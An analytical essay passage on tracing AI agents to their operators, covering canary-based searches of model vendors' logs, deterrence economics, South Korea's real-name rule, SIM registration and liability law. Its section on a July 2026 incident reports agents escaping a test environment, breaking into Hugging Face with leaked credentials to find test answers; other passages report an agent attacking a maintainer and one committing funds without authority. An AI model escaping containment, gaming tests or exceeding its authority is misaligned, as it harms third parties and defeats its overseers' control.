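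The builders propose that a government should hold the means of tracing in systems like theirs only where courts credibly restrain the people who use it. They decline to say whether China passes this test. The test is good, but it makes the most important protection depend on the courts, which are outside the design. Requiring two orders to two agencies is a useful obstacle only in a country where the courts are independent and don't defer to the police.

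Registration also excludes some people. Facial recognition makes more mistakes for some demographic groups than for others, and someone who fails the scan cannot register an agent or use the services that require registration.

### Searching the model vendor's logs

Most capable agents run on a language model that a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic hosts. The operator controls the rest of the agent, but each request to the model goes through the vendor, which logs it under an account. A victim can therefore see what an agent did to them, and the vendor can see whose account it used, but neither can see both. Chocron and colleagues link the agent's actions to the account by planting a *canary*, a distinctive piece of content that the victim's side can describe and the vendor can find in its logs.

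Suppose an unidentified agent keeps reserving and cancelling rooms through a booking platform. The trace would work like this:

1. The platform's abuse team puts an invented reference, such as HB-92KX7, in its next reply to the agent.
2. The agent passes the reply to its language model, and the vendor logs the text along with the time and the account.
3. The abuse team sends the reference and a narrow time window to each vendor that takes part.
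4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The one that finds the reference now knows which account to investigate.

The vendor can warn the account holder, suspend the account or preserve the evidence, and can disclose the holder's details if a court orders it. The operator does not have to register or cooperate.

Planting a canary is simplest when investigators can write to the agent. If they cannot, they have to guess where it will go next and leave the canary there. For instance, if an agent is contacting a company's employees in alphabetical order, investigators could put the canary in the next few inboxes. A wrong guess wastes time but does not implicate anyone, because the agent never reads the canary.

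The canary can also be existing text, if it is long and unusual enough. MJ Rathbun evidently read Shambaugh's message closing its proposal, since it replied with an attack on him. GitHub's abuse team could have asked vendors to search for a sentence from that message. The operator rotated between several models, so more than one vendor might have found it. The team would have needed to keep the time window short, because once the story spread, many people probably asked their own AI tools to read the same page, and those sessions would also have contained the sentence.

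Exact text can be lost when a voice agent mishears a reference number, a browsing agent summarises a page before passing it on, or an operator deliberately rewrites what an agent receives. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use *semantic canaries*, which are traits such as an angry tone, a particular topic or the layout of a page. A rewritten version tends to keep these traits because the agent needs them to do its work.

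One trait is not enough, since many callers are angry. The investigators therefore draw a secret set of *k* traits from a longer list and work them into what the agent reads. The vendor runs a classifier over each session and reports a match if it finds at least *m* of the *k*. If each trait appears independently with probability *p*, the chance of a match is:

P(at least m of k) = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to k

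C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* traits out of *k*. Suppose, using invented figures, that the classifier recognises each planted trait 85 per cent of the time, and that each trait also turns up by chance in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions. Requiring three of five traits would find 97 per cent of marked sessions and wrongly match 0.9 per cent of the others. Requiring all five would reduce the false matches to 0.001 per cent, but would find only 44 per cent of marked sessions.

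### Detection rates and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial twelve-turn chats. For web agents, they planted canaries in 10,000 real web pages and compared these pages with about 200,000 unmarked ones. They also built an agent that attempted fifteen security exercises on practice websites.

Exact references worked almost perfectly when the operator did not interfere. The search recovered every reference planted in a conversation or in the practice websites' responses. On ordinary web pages, the main difficulty was getting the reference to the model. References in visible text usually reached it. Even when another language model extracted the content first, more than 60 per cent of the references in each of the best-performing positions got through.

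The results for traits involve a greater trade-off. In each row below, the investigators had planted five traits and the operator was not trying to avoid detection.

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Security exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Requiring all five traits on web pages cut false matches to 2.0 per cent, but also the share of marked pages found to 86.3 per cent.

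These figures may somewhat overstate how well the classifier works. In the web and security tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find traits in. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge this but did not repeat the tests with examples of equal length. The false-match rate for the security exercises comes from only 150 sessions, so one more mistake would raise it by 0.7 percentage points. The conversations came from a small language model, whose chats may be more alike than those of real customers.

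A false-match rate of 1.5 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the vendor has to search many sessions to find one. If *N* unrelated sessions were active in the time window, the chance that a randomly chosen match is the right one is roughly:

detection rate / (detection rate + N × false-match rate)

With 10,000 unrelated conversations, the search would produce about 150 false matches and at most one true one, so fewer than one match in a hundred would be correct. Chocron and colleagues tested a stricter rule, requiring six traits out of nine. It found 79.0 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched only 0.20 per cent of the others, which would still put about 20 innocent accounts on the list. The vendor ranks the matches, so the right account may well be near the top, but a match is a lead for investigators, not proof.

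Investigators could reduce false matches by repeating the test. If they planted a new set of traits a day later and kept only the accounts that matched both times, the false matches among 10,000 conversations would fall from 150 to about two, while the chance of finding the right account would fall only to 93 per cent. These figures assume that errors in the two rounds are independent, which is probably not entirely true, because an account whose normal business involves angry customers might match twice. Exact references largely avoid the problem, since an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain HB-92KX7.

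The computation a search requires depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the vendor's whole archive. In Chocron and colleagues' benchmark, the time to find an exact reference grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text in the tokenised form that models use was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter. The largest collection tested had 13,000 documents, so the benchmark supports but does not prove their claim that the method would scale to a large vendor. Searching for traits takes more computation because a classifier has to process each session, although vendors already run similar classifiers to detect dangerous requests.

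An operator who expects to be traced can reduce the detection rate. The size of the reduction depended heavily on the setting. Web pages remained easy to trace, but in the worst case the vendor found only about a fifth of the marked conversations. Evasion also made the agents perform worse, because they lost information they needed. The method therefore works better against careless operators than determined ones.

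Searching vendor logs does not work for an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, because no such logs exist. It also depends on vendors keeping logs and answering honestly. Even a correct match leads to an account, not necessarily to a person. If the account belongs to a company that hosts other people's agents, investigators have to continue the search in that company's records.

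### The privacy cost of a log search

A log search requires nothing of operators in advance. Chen would not have to scan her face to sell a camera, and no registry would list her agents. The vendor runs the search itself and does not show investigators other customers' sessions. Chocron and colleagues also want vendors to accept only authenticated requests, limit how many they accept, and keep a record for auditors.

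But each search scans the activity of everyone who was using the vendor at the time, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A mistaken match could cause one of them to lose their account. The method also gives vendors a reason to keep customers' prompts for longer, and those prompts may contain medical questions or business secrets unrelated to the harm.

Who may request a search also matters. Chocron and colleagues would let platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure companies request one, as well as the police. This would help victims whose losses are too small to interest the police, but it would also let a company have a stranger's account investigated without going to court. The Chinese system is too restrictive, because it makes the buyer of an €80 camera depend on the state.

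Governments could misuse log searches too. An official who wanted to identify readers of a banned news site could place an unusual sentence on it and ask vendors which accounts' agents had read it. The search would work as well as it does for a fraudulent agent, because it detects what an agent has read, whether or not the agent has done anything harmful. Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors process only legitimate requests. The protocol has no other safeguard if a government can force a vendor to process illegitimate ones.

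For most everyday agents, searching logs after a serious harm seems less intrusive than compulsory registration, at least where a court has to approve the search and vendors delete old logs on schedule. The vendors already have the data, and most customers would never be investigated. Registration is easier to justify for agents that move large sums of money, because victims need a more dependable way to trace the operator, and operators usually have to identify themselves to a bank anyway.

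### The Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators had neither method in place when they traced an agent after an intrusion in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had contained the attack and notified law enforcement. Its staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They could reconstruct what the agents had done and which passwords and keys the agents had taken, but they did not know which model was behind the attack or whether a vendor hosted that model.

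The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. They had escaped from the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own either. According to its August technical report, its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as worried customers to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

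Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. At first nobody connected it to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators searched a storage account that the agents had been using on another company's platform, and found credentials for Hugging Face. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

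It took about nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to OpenAI, and the connection depended on OpenAI noticing a problem and volunteering what it had found. Hugging Face also had unusually skilled staff and excellent records of the attack. A small company without these might never have recognised the matching evidence, and an operator with something to hide would not have called. Attribution became much easier once the two companies knew where to look. By September, outside investigators were using public evidence to attribute further acts to the agents in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

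Existing credentials did not reliably show who was responsible. The agents had logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so some of the account names in the logs belonged to people who were not involved in the attack. Inside OpenAI, many test runs had shared a single credential for the server that supplied them with software, so that credential, as with Chen's sub-agents, could not show which agent had acted.

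OpenAI had also traced some earlier misbehaviour correctly without stopping what followed. Knowing which agents were responsible helps only if someone then acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff linked it to the same series of cybersecurity tests but decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had taken over the software server and it had crashed, OpenAI shut the server down and made some repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the following day.

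A registry like China's would probably not have identified these agents, because an intruder using someone else's password does not present its own credential. A log search might have identified them sooner. The agents had read internal Hugging Face files, and any unusual line from one of those files could have served as a canary. Chocron and colleagues use the case to illustrate the gap that their protocol would fill. For the search to work, Hugging Face would have had to send the line to every major vendor, and OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its internal research models as well as its customers' accounts. A vendor that thinks of tracing as a way to catch bad customers could easily leave its own experiments out of the search.

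The log search would also have failed if the attacker had run a model on its own machines. Hugging Face's staff knew this was possible because they were doing it themselves to analyse the attack. They had first tried commercial models, but the vendors' safeguards blocked their requests, which were full of attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own servers, where no vendor could log their requests.

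## How being traceable changes an operator's incentives

Tracing an agent to its operator helps the person the agent harmed. It protects other people only if operators expect to be traced and take more care as a result. Economists have a simple model of when that happens. South Korea's real-name rule for online comments, and laws in many countries that make people register SIM cards, provide some evidence on whether it happens in practice.

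### When a precaution is worth its cost

*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People weigh what they would gain against the possible punishment, taking into account how likely it is. A government can therefore discourage crime by raising either the punishment or the chance of it. But enforcement also costs money. According to the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, Becker aimed to minimise the combined cost of crime and enforcement, which can mean tolerating some crime.

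Steven Shavell and other economists applied similar reasoning to accidents. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), people who are liable for the harm they cause will, under ideal conditions, take care up to the point where more care would cost more than it saves. Those conditions are that everyone is rational, fully informed and uninsured, and that the courts work properly. The last condition isn't met when nobody can find the operator.

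An operator who cares only about money will take a precaution if:

(q₀ − q₁) × π × min(L, A) ≥ c

Here *c* is the cost of the precaution, *q₀* is the chance of harm without it and *q₁* the chance with it. *L* is the damages a court would award and *A* is the operator's assets, since an operator cannot pay more than it has. The enforcement probability, π, is the chance that a harm ends in a sanction on the operator:

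π = chance of being traced × chance of being within a court's reach × chance of being held liable

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. A credential raises only the first.

Suppose a company called Larkfield Parts runs an agent that collects prices from suppliers' websites. Each year, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting a supplier's ordering system and causing $200,000 of damage. For $3,000 a year, Larkfield could buy a monitoring service that halts the agent when it does something unusual, which would cut the chance to 1 per cent. These figures are invented.

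The monitoring would prevent an average of $8,000 of damage a year (4 per cent of $200,000), well above its $3,000 cost. But the supplier bears the damage, so Larkfield saves money only if it would otherwise have had to pay for it. Suppose that Larkfield has ample assets, and that a court could reach it in 90 per cent of cases and would hold it liable in 70 per cent of those. Larkfield's decision then depends on how likely the supplier is to trace the agent.

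| Chance of being traced | π | Larkfield's expected saving from monitoring | Does it buy the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.126 | $1,008 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.315 | $2,520 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.378 | $3,024 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | $4,788 | Yes |

Larkfield breaks even when π is 0.375, which corresponds to a tracing chance of about 0.6. A credential that raised that chance from 0.2 to 0.5 would help many victims find the operator but would not change what Larkfield does.

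The effect is more gradual across many companies because their costs differ. If 1,000 companies ran similar agents and their monitoring costs were spread evenly from $0 to $8,000, the share that bought monitoring would equal π. Raising the chance of being traced from 0.2 to 0.95 would increase the number of companies buying monitoring from 126 to about 599 and reduce expected accidents from about 45 a year to 26.

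The other two factors limit what a credential can achieve. Even if every victim could trace the operator, π would be only 0.63, and Larkfield would not pay $6,000 for monitoring that prevented $8,000 of damage. If courts held operators liable in 40 per cent of cases instead of 70, π could not exceed 0.36, and Larkfield would not buy the $3,000 service even with a perfect credential.

The formula leaves out other reasons Larkfield may have to take care. If its agent ruined Larkfield's own orders, or its customers', the company would lose money even if nobody sued. Trout argues that such market forces add to the effect of liability when a product harms the people who buy it. They do much less to protect strangers, such as a supplier who never chose to deal with the agent, so traceability matters most when strangers are harmed.

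### Multiplying the damages

If a supplier can rarely find the company responsible, a court could compensate by awarding higher damages when the supplier does find it. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts should ordinarily award damages above the harm if, and only if, the responsible party had a significant chance of escaping liability. The standard formula multiplies the harm by 1/π, where π is the probability that the responsible party is held liable. With a tracing probability of 0.2, Larkfield's multiplier is 1/0.126, or about 7.9, so a court would award about $1.59 million for $200,000 of damage. Larkfield's expected saving from monitoring would then be the full $8,000, as if it paid for every accident.

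If courts applied this rule, operators would also have less reason to avoid credentials. An operator with a 0.95 chance of being traced would face a multiplier of only 1.7, so the same accident would cost it about $334,000. An accident would cost both operators $200,000 on average, so an operator would save no money by hiding.

Courts would struggle to apply the formula because they would have to estimate π, which depends on how many similar harms were never traced. They might use an average instead. Suppose half of all operators have a 0.2 chance of being traced and half have a 0.95 chance, and courts use the average π of about 0.36 for everyone. Damages would be about $552,000, and most of the burden would fall on the operators who had made themselves identifiable. An operator that is hard to trace would expect monitoring to save it $2,783, so it would still not buy the $3,000 service.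 An easily traced operator would be willing to pay up to $13,217 to prevent $8,000 of damage.

Another obstacle is that courts generally reserve punitive damages for intentional or morally reprehensible conduct, and merely skipping some monitoring would often not qualify. Calandrillo (2012) sees no economic justification for this requirement and would allow punitive damages without egregious conduct where a defendant had previously escaped liability. Even if courts agreed, many small operators could not pay $1.59 million.

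However, the full multiplier may not be necessary. Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* points out that better behaviour usually lowers the chance of punishment as well as the chance of harm. If a court would hold Larkfield liable in 70 per cent of cases without monitoring but only 10 per cent with it, because monitoring shows reasonable care, Larkfield would have an extra reason to buy monitoring. Damages of about $490,000 would then be enough to persuade it, even with a 0.2 chance of being traced. That is less than a third of what the standard formula requires, though still well above the harm. This extra incentive depends on whether courts judge operators by the care they took. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault, if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway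 AI*, 2026).

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, a credential that raises the chance of tracing Larkfield from 0.2 to 0.95 has the same effect as raising the damages from $200,000 to $950,000. Becker saw that this gives a government a reason to raise fines, which costs little, rather than catch more offenders, which costs a great deal. A credential weakens that reason because it makes operators cheaper to catch.

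If a credential can make penalties more certain at reasonable cost, there are good reasons to prefer that to making them larger. A company with $300,000 can't lose more than that, so much of a $950,000 penalty has no effect on it, while a higher chance of losing $200,000 counts in full. Overconfidence, which Trout lists among the things that distort decisions about safety, also weakens rare penalties. A founder who is sure that the agent will behave, or that nobody will trace it, will ignore even a very large penalty.

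Research on crime has generally found that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more consistently than longer sentences do. Becker could explain this by supposing that offenders like risk, and so mind a small chance of severe punishment less than a large chance of mild punishment. The economist Michael Mueller-Smith found that long sentences often turned prisoners into career criminals and so increased crime, according to the University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015).

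That last finding has little bearing on agents, because it concerns what prison does to the people in it, not whether the threat of a long sentence deters anyone else. A company that pays damages is not exposed to other criminals the way a prisoner is. The more general finding is relevant, but most of the evidence for it comes from individuals committing ordinary crimes, and none of it covers what happens when a government raises the chance of being caught by registering people's identities.

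### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried making online commenters traceable. From July 2007, the largest websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted, usually by checking a name and national registration number with a credit-rating agency. Readers still saw only a nickname. The website had to keep the identity records while a post was online and for six months afterwards. The rule applied to 35 sites in 2007 and to 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

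According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 decision, the real-name rule was meant to make users more careful about what they wrote by reminding them that they could be identified and then prosecuted or sued. Online libel carried up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $20,000 at the time. The case for agent credentials is similar, with the operator's name withheld until someone needs it.

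Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, collected about two million posts from a political forum on one of the country's largest portals and searched them for 34 swear words. They compared the 60 days before and after the rule took effect with the same periods a year earlier. They did the same for a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, where the rule should have made little difference.

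| Share of posts with swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Portal, 2007 (rule introduced between the periods) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper, 2007 (rule introduced between the periods) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the portal fell by 1.45 percentage points when the rule took effect, having risen by 0.73 points at the same time the year before. Slanderous expressions also became less common. By the paper's own counts, they fell from about 31 to 28 per cent of posts. (It prints 22.7 per cent for the second figure, which does not match those counts.)

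The results fit the deterrence theory, but the last row of the table is a reason for caution. Swearing on the newspaper's forum fell by 1.71 points in 2006, when there was no new rule. Political arguments become more and less heated over time, and a change as large as the one on the portal can evidently happen without a new law.

The people who swore before the rule did not become noticeably more polite as a group. Cho and Kim identified 199 people who had sworn on the portal in the month before the rule took effect. In the following month, 31.7 per cent of them swore again, as did 30.2 per cent of the comparison group from 2006. The overall improvement may therefore have come largely from changes in who was posting, or from people who had not sworn recently.

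One explanation is that the rule did not make most users much easier to trace. Cho and Kim mention that most large Korean websites already checked registration numbers when people signed up, so existing members had nothing new to do. The Constitutional Court said that investigators could often identify an offender from an internet address. In the Larkfield example, raising the chance of being traced from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the expected saving from monitoring by only $252, which would change few decisions. If the rule did improve behaviour, it may have done so partly by reminding people they were traceable.

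Other studies found smaller or more mixed effects. Woo, Nah and Choi's *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* ("An empirical study of what the real-name system did to message boards", 2010) examined another portal before and after the rule. Abuse became less common only in replies to abusive posts. It did not decline in original posts or in replies to posts that were not abusive. Cho and Kim criticise the study for its small sample and for covering only ten days before and ten days after the change.

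The South Korean government's evidence on whether its internet real-name system reduced abuse is inconsistent. *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택* ("The internet real-name system and the choice of detours"; Han and Kim, 2011) cites a 2007 study for the communications ministry that found fewer malicious comments, especially those with severe swearing. By 2012 the Constitutional Court had seen the regulator's research and found no evidence in it of a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Poynter (2012) quotes a TechCrunch report that put the reduction at 0.9 per cent.

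The least favourable result comes from the rule's last months. In *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, Cho and Kwon (2015) analysed 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign. The government had already announced that it would repeal the rule, and only five of the sites still verified identities. On those five, 18.1 per cent of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5 per cent on the others.

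The verifying sites may have had ruder comments for reasons other than the identity checks, since the sites had chosen whether to keep verifying and their commenters differed. People who wrote ten or more comments produced 48 per cent of all comments on the verifying sites, but only 21 per cent on the rest. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much each person wrote, but this does not remove other differences between the newspapers' readers. Even so, the result makes a large, lasting improvement from the rule less likely.

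Cho and Kwon also found that people who logged in through a social media account, which let readers see their profile, wrote fewer abusive comments (10.7 per cent) than people who did not (17.0 per cent). This may be because polite people were more willing to show their profiles. A later change at Naver, the largest Korean portal, avoided this problem because it applied to everyone. According to *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, malicious comments fell after Naver began showing readers each user's past comments, but so did every other kind of comment. Embarrassment in front of other readers may restrain people more than a remote chance of prosecution, although it also seems to make them say less.

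### What the rule cost

The real-name rule may have discouraged legitimate comments as well. Woo and colleagues found fewer posts, fewer replies and more deletions after it took effect. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy* reports a clear short-term drop in comments on the portal Daum and a probable continuing decline. Cho and Kim found an early but not lasting fall in posts on the portal they studied, and thought political controversies at the time affected posting more than the rule did.

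A few government critics avoided the rule by moving to foreign services, but Han and Kim judge that most people stayed because they did not want to leave familiar sites and lose the reputations they had built there. Websites could avoid the rule more easily. In April 2010 the technology news site Bloter closed its comment section so that it would not have to check identities. Three months later it opened a new one that displayed comments written through social media accounts, which the rule did not cover. By March 2011 about 110 organisations had adopted similar systems, and the regulator had decided not to apply the rule to them for the time being. A requirement for agent credentials could fail in the same way if services could easily reclassify themselves.

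Hackers also targeted the identity records. In July 2011 they stole the personal information of about 35 million users of the websites Nate and Cyworld, and the government said it would scrap the rule, as Index on Censorship reported in *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). In August 2012, before the repeal had taken effect, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It held that the harm to free expression and privacy outweighed any public benefit, and that enforcing existing laws against illegal posts would deter people more effectively.

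The Court later upheld identity checks for mobile phone contracts, however, so South Korea still keeps a register of phone customers, as many other governments do.

### Registering SIM cards

Many countries require anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card to show identification, mainly so that police can trace the phones that criminals use. Governments often expect this to deter crime as well. When President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed the Philippines' SIM registration law in 2022, he promised "a strong deterrence against the commission of wrongdoing", according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*.

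Nobody seems to have shown that SIM registration reduces crime. The GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, said in *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) that there was no evidence that it did, and repeated this in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016). Its members have to carry out the registration, so they have an interest in saying this. But *More questions than answers*, an Institute for Security Studies article on Tanzania's register, also finds no empirical evidence that registration reduces crime and no proof that it improves law enforcement.

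Mexico provides the most direct evidence. It introduced SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an official assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted. Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* quotes this finding from the GSMA. *From anonymity to accountability*, by the software company Cerillion, adds that extortion rose by 40 per cent while the register was running, and that criminals reportedly used up to 18 SIM cards in their schemes. There was no comparison group, so extortion might have risen even faster without the register, and the percentage is weak evidence of its effect. The assessment is more informative because it found that the register was not helping investigators.

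Registration could deter crime even if there is no evidence that it does. To measure deterrence properly, researchers would have to compare crime in places that introduced registration at different times, and account for other changes in policing. A small reduction in crime could easily have gone unnoticed, though a large one repeated across many countries would have been harder to miss.

The theory suggests why SIM registration might fail against criminals. An extortionist can avoid the register by asking someone else to buy a SIM card, as Statewatch points out, or by buying a stolen or fraudulently registered one. The extortionist's chance of being traced then stays about the same, while ordinary customers become easier to trace. Those customers also face new risks from the register, as when a hacker exposed 1.3 billion SIM registration details in Indonesia in 2022.

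### From commenters and criminals to operators

Credentials could be more effective for AI agents than the Korean rule was for commenters. That rule probably made commenters only slightly easier to trace, but nobody could trace MJ Rathbun's operator when the agent attacked Shambaugh, and most agents on the open web still do not disclose whom they represent. Raising an operator's chance of being traced from 20% to 95% should affect its decisions much more than raising it from 90% to 95%. The effect will be smaller where a hosting company or model vendor already knows the operator and cooperates with investigators.

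Operators also have more opportunity than commenters to weigh costs against risks. An angry reader can write an insult in ten seconds without thinking about defamation law. Larkfield decides once a year whether to buy monitoring, perhaps with a lawyer's advice, which is much closer to the choice Becker and Shavell had in mind. However, some commenters may have held back because they felt watched as they typed, and that feeling cannot restrain an operator who instructed the agent last week and is not watching when it acts. A credential therefore helps only if the operator has considered liability beforehand and limited the agent accordingly.

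The experience with SIM cards is a better guide to operators who intend harm. A fraudster who runs an agent to steal money has no interest in monitoring that would prevent the theft, and will pay for someone else's identity. Careless operators have less reason to hide, but they may still be tempted. With the credential, Larkfield's monitoring and expected damages come to about $4,197 a year. If it could hide, returning to a 0.2 chance of being traced, and drop the monitoring, its expected cost would be $1,260. Hiding would save it $2,937 a year, so the credential works only if hiding costs Larkfield more than that, for example because useful services would refuse its agent.

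Operators' beliefs about the probability of enforcement matter as much as the true probability. A rise in π to 0.6 will not lead Larkfield to buy monitoring if its managers have never heard of anyone being traced and sued. The builders of China's agent registry plan to publish how often the authorities trace an agent. These figures could help operators judge the risk if they also showed how many traces led to a penalty.

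Finally, some operators will respond by running fewer agents instead of safer ones. This is sometimes the right result. If Larkfield's agent is worth only $2,000 a year to the company, but would need $3,000 of monitoring and still cause an average of $2,000 in damage to suppliers, everyone is better off if Larkfield switches it off. But operators do not always receive the benefits their agents produce. A volunteer whose agent fixes bugs in free software bears all the legal risk, while thousands of strangers benefit. The volunteer might stop after the first threatening letter even if the agent did far more good than harm, much as some Koreans seem to have stopped commenting.

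## What a traced operator or developer can be made to answer for

In the Larkfield example, a credential that raised the chance of tracing the company to 0.95 was enough to make it buy monitoring. The calculation assumed that a court with power over Larkfield would hold it liable in 70 per cent of cases. If the figure were 30 per cent, π would be 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.26. Monitoring would then save Larkfield about $2,052 a year in expected damages, less than its $3,000 cost, so the company would not buy it. At this tracing rate, monitoring pays for itself only if such a court would hold Larkfield liable in at least 44 per cent of cases.

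That chance depends largely on the legal rule the court applies. Some rules make the agent's developer liable instead of its operator, and under those rules a credential that names only the operator is of little use to the victim.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose Larkfield's agent has corrupted a supplier's ordering system, and the supplier has used the agent's credential to trace it to Larkfield. The supplier could base a claim on any of four rules, though the details vary between countries.

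| Rule | Usual defendant | What the supplier must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Operator or developer | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused foreseeable damage | "We were careful", or "nobody could have foreseen this" |
| Strict liability | Whoever carries on the risky activity | The activity caused the damage | "Something else caused it" |
| Vicarious liability | Operator, in the role of an employer | The agent did something that would be a legal wrong if an employee did it at work | "The agent is not an employee", or "it had abandoned its task" |
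| Product liability | Developer or seller | A defect in the product caused the damage | "The product was safe, and the operator misused it" |

Negligence is the most likely basis for a claim against Larkfield. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Larkfield would fail this test, because $3,000 of monitoring would have prevented an average of $8,000 of damage a year. But the supplier would have to prove those figures, and Larkfield and its developer hold most of the evidence.

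The supplier must also show that monitoring would probably have prevented this particular accident. It has a good argument, because monitoring cuts the yearly risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and so would have prevented four out of five accidents. If the only service on sale cut the risk to 3 per cent, it would still be worth $3,000, since it would prevent $4,000 of damage a year. But it would have prevented only two out of five accidents, so no supplier could show from those figures that it would probably have prevented a particular one. Unless the agent's logs showed that monitoring would have prevented the accident, Larkfield would win every case and have no reason to buy the service.

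Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Many courts reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property.

Foreseeability is harder to judge for agents than for most machines. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, observes that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that courts can describe the risk more generally. Larkfield could have foreseen that an unsupervised agent might damage a supplier's system, even though it could not have foreseen that its agent would use a forgotten administrator password. Yao accepts that this helps show that somebody had a duty to take care, but thinks it does not settle how to divide blame between operator and developer.

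With a 30 per cent chance of liability, the extra incentive that negligence law gives operators to take care does not make monitoring worth buying for Larkfield. Even if monitoring guaranteed that the company would win every case, it would save $2,565 a year, less than the price of the monitoring.

Under strict liability, the supplier would not have to show that Larkfield was careless. If in 95 per cent of cases the supplier could prove that the agent caused the damage, monitoring would save Larkfield about $6,498 a year, and the credential would again be enough. Courts traditionally reserve strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that they add the training and deployment of advanced AI. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he still thinks that the law would have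 to change before AI companies properly answered for what their systems do.

Vicarious liability would also spare the supplier from proving that Larkfield was careless, but courts would have to extend the rule to AI agents. The rule makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a person who can commit a legal wrong. Product liability is uncertain in the United States because courts have not settled whether software is a product. Claimants there who allege a defective design usually also have to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which can be almost as hard as proving negligence.

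### When less control means less liability

Employers are generally liable for their employees' wrongs because they control how the employees work. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a builder, is generally not liable for the contractor's mistakes, because they specify the result and the contractor chooses the method. If courts applied this distinction to AI agents, an operator could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) takes this point from the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who calls the resulting incentives perverse.

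Suppose Larkfield can pay $3,000 a year for staff to supervise the agent, which cuts the risk of an accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, as monitoring did. If courts held Larkfield liable 70 per cent of the time whether or not it supervised, supervision and expected damages would together cost it $4,197 a year, compared with $5,985 without supervision, so it would supervise. But if an unsupervised agent looked like an independent contractor, and the chance of liability fell to 30 per cent, leaving the agent unsupervised would cost only $2,565. Larkfield would then save $1,632 a year by not supervising, and its suppliers' average losses would rise from $2,000 to $10,000.

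Yao applies the contractor comparison to a real case. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, which Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that the agent chose how to pursue Heyneman's goal, so the main responsibility could lie with the companies that let it negotiate payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to sign contracts.

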